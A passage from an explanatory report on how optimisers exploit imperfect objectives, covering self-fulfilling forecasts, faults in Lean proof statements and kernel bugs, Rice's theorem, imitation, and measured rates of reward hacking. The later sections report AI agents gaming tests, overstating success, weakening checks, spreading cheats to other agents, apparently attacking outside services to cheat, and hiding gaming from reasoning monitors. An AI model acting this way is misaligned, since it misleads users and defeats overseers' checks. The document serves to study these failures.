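However, accuracy then affects the score far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 25, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 65 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is a half. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires K = 250, which raises the factor to about 10¹⁸. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this problem. They also prove that, with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the only assumption is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events.

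A forecaster scored by a rule that makes forecasts accurate still prefers some self-fulfilling forecasts to others. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score of a self-fulfilling forecast is a strictly convex function of the probability it states, so the forecast with the best score is always the one with the lowest or highest probability. In the bank example, no such rule would favour 60% over both 10% and 90%.

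Another repair changes the training process so that it does not reward the forecaster for influencing the event. The trainer holds the chance of the event fixed, adjusts the forecast to match it, lets people respond to the new forecast, and repeats. If this process settles, the final forecast is accurate, and the starting point determines which self-fulfilling forecast it reaches. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. The second result is bad for the bank, but the training did not select it for its score.

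Others have proposed asking for forecasts of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This removes the forecast's influence on the outcome, but a decision-maker often wants to know what will happen after acting on the forecast.

The problem also arises when a forecaster advises on a choice. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 10%. If the forecaster reports both rates honestly, the doctor chooses A and the forecaster's average penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster claims that A cures only 5%, the doctor chooses B, so the false claim is never tested and the average penalty falls to 0.09.

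*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two forecasters compete, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Suppose both know the true cure rates, each earns the other's penalty minus its own, and the doctor uses the higher forecast for each treatment. If both are honest, each earns zero whichever treatment the doctor chooses, so neither gains from steering the doctor towards the more predictable one. If one understates A's cure rate, the doctor still chooses A because of the other's forecast, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.30 on average. The paper proves that zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the choice, and that no other way of scoring the forecasters jointly does so. In its toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to influence events even when the environment rewarded it.

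### Proofs that a computer checks

A designer can also ask for something that a computer can verify completely. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its *kernel* is the part that checks them. Suppose an agent earns a reward for any output that the kernel accepts as a proof of a stated theorem. If the kernel is *sound*, meaning it accepts only valid proofs, every output that earns the reward proves the theorem. This holds no matter how the agent searches or how much it optimises.

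The computer-checked proofs of 2026 show what very heavy optimisation can produce under such a standard. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. The agents exchanged almost 5 million messages and found a proof after 88 hours, at a computing cost of several million dollars. Another AI model spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean.

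OpenAI proved that for any positive viscosity, a smooth force can make the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays bounded. This settles the official prize problem if the Lean statement is equivalent to the official one.

The agents had little room to cheat there because OpenAI took the statement from a public collection of Lean problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, reports that OpenAI changed only notation and other technical details. Mathematicians also used statements already in the collection to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere.

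### Proving the wrong theorem

A sound kernel guarantees only that the formal statement is proved, and that statement may differ from what its author meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

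That mistake makes the statement false, so an agent cannot earn a reward by proving it. A mistake that makes a statement easier creates a loophole. In a problem about repeating patterns, the Lean version assumed that a pattern had a certain period and no smaller one. But Lean's definition counted zero as a period of every pattern, so the assumptions contradicted each other and an agent could derive any conclusion from them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman found this case while checking five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants for *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). Their tools produced machine-checked evidence of 398 faults, such as counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, though some faults appear in several variants of the same set.

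Maintainers of the Formal Conjectures collection have corrected 291 faulty statements. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many zero coefficients above its highest power. No polynomial meets that requirement, so any claim about all such polynomials was trivially true. An audit of 100 statements, mostly about solved problems, found 14 that did not match their sources. Of the 14, seven were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

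Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than readers assume. Xena reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems in October 2026, and that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed more, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved more.

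Checking a statement can be a large job. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, in Lean. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who had checked all the important ones. The writer thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the system proved the theorem.

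Trying to prove a statement can expose mistakes in it. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run automated provers on the collection, and the proofs and disproofs they find mostly reveal mistakes in the statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, found three false statements that repeated AI reviews had missed. The AI agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

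A successful proof may also rest on extra assumptions. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6-Sol translated a paper into Lean over eight days. The translation exposed gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But when the author compared the result with the manuscript, two parts of the main theorem still depended on assumptions that did not follow from the paper's own. Further work removed those extra assumptions.

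Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities is too hard in general. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes its own statement, but readers cannot use it to check the written argument.

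### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and may contain mistakes. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the disproof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan turned the disproof into a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after the bug was reported.

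According to the release notes from Lean (2026), this exploit worked even against comparator, the tool recommended for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An independently written checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that one file could exploit both. Using several checkers therefore reduces the risk without removing it. The notes also describe another kernel bug from the same month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and which comparator blocked.

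Faults outside the kernel can matter too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug that let Lean report success without the kernel checking the proof. At least three proofs claimed for an AI prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, passed because of it.

### Tests and proofs

Most AI systems that write software face a weaker check, the *unit test*, which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If a designer tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that only stores the three answers will pass. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so a million tests cover only about one in 18 trillion of them.

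Random tests can still give statistical evidence. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. Passing is therefore evidence of a low failure rate on inputs like those in the tests, but it gives little protection against rare inputs that someone chooses deliberately.

A proof can guarantee the intended behaviour on every input if the specification is complete. Suppose the designer asks only for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The designer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

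### No general test of behaviour

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, applies to any property that depends only on what programs compute, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. A designer therefore can't build a tool that reads any AI system's code and always determines correctly whether the system behaves as intended.

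The proof shows that such a tool would solve a problem that Alan Turing had already proved unsolvable, namely determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops:

1. Let A be a program that behaves as intended, and suppose that a program that never answers does not.
2. Take any program M. Build a new program B that first runs M, ignores the result and then does whatever A would do.
3. If M stops, B behaves as intended. If M runs forever, B never answers, so it does not behave as intended.
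4. The tool's verdict on B would therefore reveal whether M stops, which no tool can do for every M.

If silence counts as intended behaviour, the same argument works with a misbehaving program in place of A.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They explain it with a system that runs the proposed tool on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. They assume a *judge*, a function that correctly determines whether each output is acceptable for its input. The theorem therefore concerns verifying a system, even when the objective is perfect. It involves no proxy and doesn't prove any of the grades of gaming, not even misranking.

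Some writers draw much broader conclusions from the same mathematics. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) describes computers as "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms" before running them. Turing's result rules out only a prediction method that works for every program. We can easily predict, for example, what a program will do if it only prints "hello" and stops.

Particular programs can be proved correct, and designers can choose to run only those with proofs. A programmer or an AI system can submit a program with a proof that it meets its specification, and a checker only has to verify the proof. The designer will reject some good programs because nobody has proved them correct, but a sound checker will never accept a program that violates the specification.

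Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proved properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. In their simplest design, the judge examines every output of a model before anyone receives it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a safe default that the judge is known to approve. Every output the system returns is therefore acceptable, whatever the model does. With a poor model, however, the system may return the default most of the time.

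The design works only if the model stops, because otherwise the judge has nothing to examine. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops, but an agent that calls it repeatedly may not. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent to stop. The designer must also decide what the judge examines, since a judge that approves each action separately may miss harm caused by a sequence of actions.

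They also claim that if a system is guaranteed to stop, its alignment and other properties become decidable. This also requires a limit on the size of the inputs. For example, a system could receive a number n, run some program M for n steps and misbehave if M has finished. The system always stops, but determining whether it ever misbehaves would mean determining whether M ever stops. With a limit on input size, one could in principle try every input, though even 100-bit inputs allow about 10³⁰ possibilities.

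### Copying a demonstrator

Objectives that score actions, such as imitation, can use a proper scoring rule too. Let q(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, and p(a) the probability that the imitator gives it. The *logarithmic score* pays ln p(a) when the demonstrator takes action a, so its average is

$$\sum_a q(a)\ln p(a).$$

This rule is strictly proper, so the best imitator acts with exactly the demonstrator's probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers use the same formula, with the sign reversed, to train language models to predict text.

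An imitator that scores close to the best possible average is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the demonstrator on any true objective whose values lie between 0 and 1. Let d be the gap between the imitator's average score and the best possible one. This gap equals the KL divergence of the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two give to any event differ by at most √(d/2). The imitator's expected true value is therefore at most √(d/2) below the demonstrator's.

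The gaps add up over many steps. A gap of 0.0002 per step gives d = 0.02 over 100 steps, which limits the loss to 0.1. Over 10,000 steps, d is 2 and the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The gap must also be an average over everything the demonstrator might do, which a finite set of demonstrations can only estimate.

Imitation spares the designer from listing every bad outcome, but it doesn't reward doing better than the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator delivers 90% of mugs to the sink and carelessly leaves the rest on the table. An imitator that does the same has an average score of −0.33. One that delivers 99% scores lower, at −0.47, although the owner would prefer it. The imitation objective therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order, and its best policy is worse than the owner wants, though that policy does no net harm compared with the demonstrator.

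A quantiliser lets a designer move gradually away from imitation. It is a pure imitator when it keeps all of its base distribution, and it moves further from imitation as it keeps less.

Imitation also has a version of the self-fulfilling forecast. If people begin to write like chatbots and developers train new models on that writing, the models influence the text they are supposed to copy. Ordinary training holds the text fixed while it adjusts the model, as in the repair that repeatedly retrains a forecaster, so it does not reward a model for making people more predictable. An objective would reward that if it measured the model's accuracy after people had responded to the model.

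### When the task is only part of the aim

People who set a narrow task usually want more than its score measures. A valid proof, for example, may still be hard for mathematicians to learn from. Quanta Magazine reported that Tristan Buckmaster, who used AI to prove results related to the Navier–Stokes problem, told readers that one of the resulting papers "can only be described as AI slop". According to the equidistribution paper, AI-generated drafts tended to leave readers to work out the structure of a correct argument themselves.

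Lean guarantees only that a proof is valid, and that guarantee still holds if the aim is a proof that people can understand. But validity is then a proxy that leaves out readability, so an unreadable proof scores as well as a clear one. A designer who adds readability to the objective has to measure it, perhaps with human ratings or another model's judgement, and an agent may be able to game that measure.

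## Do real optimisers find the loopholes that the theorems allow?

Current AI systems do find and use loopholes. Researchers have measured rates of gaming from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task, the instructions and the definition of gaming. These rates can't be derived from the existence theorems.

### From 2022 to the present

Pan and co-authors (2022) trained agents in nine settings where the proxy differed from the true objective, and the agents gamed the proxy in five of them. Gaming could begin suddenly as agents became more capable, so a weak agent's good behaviour was a poor guide to a stronger agent's.

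Gao and co-authors (2022) used a large reward model as the true objective and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a small model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. However, the reward models that Kwa and colleagues later measured had mostly light tails.

Later work has found a similar divergence in coding agents. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between an agent's proxy score and its real score widens as the agent is allowed more steps.

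The evidence on capability is less consistent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, compares several studies. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally game more, except for GPT models. More capable models also generally gamed more on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models, but they gamed less on SpecBench. Rogero sees a clearer trend in how sophisticated the exploits are.

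### What collections of cases can show

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, including 16 newly documented first-hand accounts, from the work of over 100 researchers. The collection focuses on behaviour that surprised people who were studying something else, and mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke misbehaviour.

The anecdotes show that optimisers find loopholes in many kinds of machine learning, but they don't show how often, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened. The 26 cases could have come from a hundred projects or a hundred thousand. Collections can also understate the problem because they leave out exploits that nobody noticed.

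A single case can still matter a great deal. Rogero describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. However rare such attacks are, they do more harm than if the models had simply failed the tests.

### Measured rates

Four recent measurements show how much the result depends on the design:

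- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as analysing logs. Each job had an honest solution as well as possible shortcuts.
- Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbid writing code to fit particular tests, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules.
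- Cursor, as Rogero reports, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a public coding benchmark. The auditor looked for solutions that the model had retrieved instead of working out.
- Transluce (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It counted severe cases in which an agent overstated its success or weakened checks on its work without permission.

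| Source | Situation | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 models, honest solution available | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Vaid | One model working alone, no honest way to pass | 7% of agents |
| *SpecBench* | Three models on two benchmarks | 78.5% on one, 44.1% on the other |
| Cursor, cited by Rogero | One model's successful solutions | 63% retrieved |
| Transluce | Public collection of real sessions | 1.8% overstated success, 1.9% weakened checks |
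| Transluce | Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% overstated success, 0.0% weakened checks |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling different kinds of gaming into one rate. It recommends that each study report, among other things, whether the agent could inspect the tests and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

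The figures also differ in how much harm they represent. A retrieved solution may work, in which case the user loses nothing, but the benchmark no longer measures the model's ability. Thaman's count likewise includes runs that reached the right answer by a forbidden route. Transluce's severe cases are closer to real harm, since they require either flagrant misconduct or serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. AI judges made those classifications, and the models worked on different sets of sessions, so the data don't support a ranking of the models.

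Gaming can make a measurement unreliable even when it harms nobody. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

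Telling a model not to cheat may have little effect. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites, a model gamed the task in 80% of attempts, both under the original prompt and when asked not to cheat. The rate was 70% when it was asked not to reward hack and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

### Difficulty and training

Thaman found that some models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, likewise found that coding models rarely looked for leaked answers on easy problems and typically started looking when honest work had stalled.

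Harder problems can also reduce cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested small models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. On a harder set of programming problems, cheating accounted for 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, less than on an easier set. This is probably because the harder problems also made cheating harder. Both results fit the idea that gaming depends on how hard the exploit is compared with honest work.

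Gaming rates also vary with training. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the same pretraining. The one that then received mainly reinforcement learning gamed 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the other. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap. Rogero also cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed.

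Results from one setting transfer poorly to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Thaman, Gui and Vaid each kept the set of tools fixed, so none of them tested Wang and Huang's prediction that gaming grows with the number of tools.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

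Agents that share their work can all use a loophole that only one of them has found. If each of 256 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is about 23%.

Vaid studied this kind of copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. Agents in a team could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

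Approval seems to matter as well as knowledge of the method. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying who wrote it, raised cheating only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they had no example to copy.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that the check had accepted it.

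Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating reached 30% after three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

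The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' exploits far more often than GPT-5.5, so the Opus 5.5 result may not hold for Claude models in general. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

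### Loopholes that stayed unused

Strong optimisation does not always lead to gaming. Dharna and colleagues describe how AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard human opening patterns, then dropped some in favour of its own, which top players now study.

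In both cases the reward was winning the game, which was also what the designers wanted. The reward also matched the designers' goal when 10,000 agents found a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. These successes show that optimisation pressure alone doesn't cause gaming, but they don't show that an inaccurate proxy could be optimised as hard without being gamed.

A better test is to give a system an obviously faulty proxy and see whether it finds the fault. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable grader. The problem descriptions contained hints about the flaws, but during reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits.

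EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. The researchers had the resources for only limited training, so longer runs might have produced more gaming.

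Negative results like this may be under-reported, because researchers who study gaming usually look for settings that produce it. EleutherAI itself planned to concentrate on GPT-OSS for that reason.

### Does patching reduce gaming or move it?

Closing loopholes can reduce gaming substantially. Thaman made the test environment harder to exploit, for example by removing access to files that the models didn't need. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

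Gui shows that a patch can block an exploit without removing the tendency behind it. The environment contained no leaked answers and had no network connection, but nearly every model still searched for answers on some of the 20 tasks. Gui chose those tasks for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often models search on typical tasks. Gui thinks the models learned to search during earlier training in environments that did leak answers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

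Patching is less effective when the system continues to train against the patched objective. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated systems of rules. They made 32 of these by taking real regulations and removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a model to score well under the rules and added a patch whenever the model found a loophole.

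On the real regulations, training rediscovered loopholes matching 61% of the removed amendments. Sampling the untrained model the same number of times found 54%, so simple best-of-n search could find many of the loopholes. As the patches accumulated, the search kept moving to subtler loopholes. The study's design encouraged this, because strategies earned no reward if they violated a patch and extra reward if they beat the previous best score. The study started from rules with known loopholes, so it doesn't show how many ordinary rules have them.

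Rogero reports that something similar happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attacks. Models in training had gained control of an internal software system. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to use the same system to communicate.

Even so, repeated patching can make exploits harder to find. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one AI agent attacks a benchmark's grader while another repairs it. Each repair leads the attacker to new exploits, but the repaired graders also resist more of the attacks the researchers had kept out of the process. This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, since a patched proxy can still misrank some policies even if those policies are harder to find.

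Some patches only hide gaming. Developers can detect many exploits by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Rogero cites research showing that if developers also penalise suspicious reasoning during training, models can learn to keep gaming and leave the evidence out of what they write.
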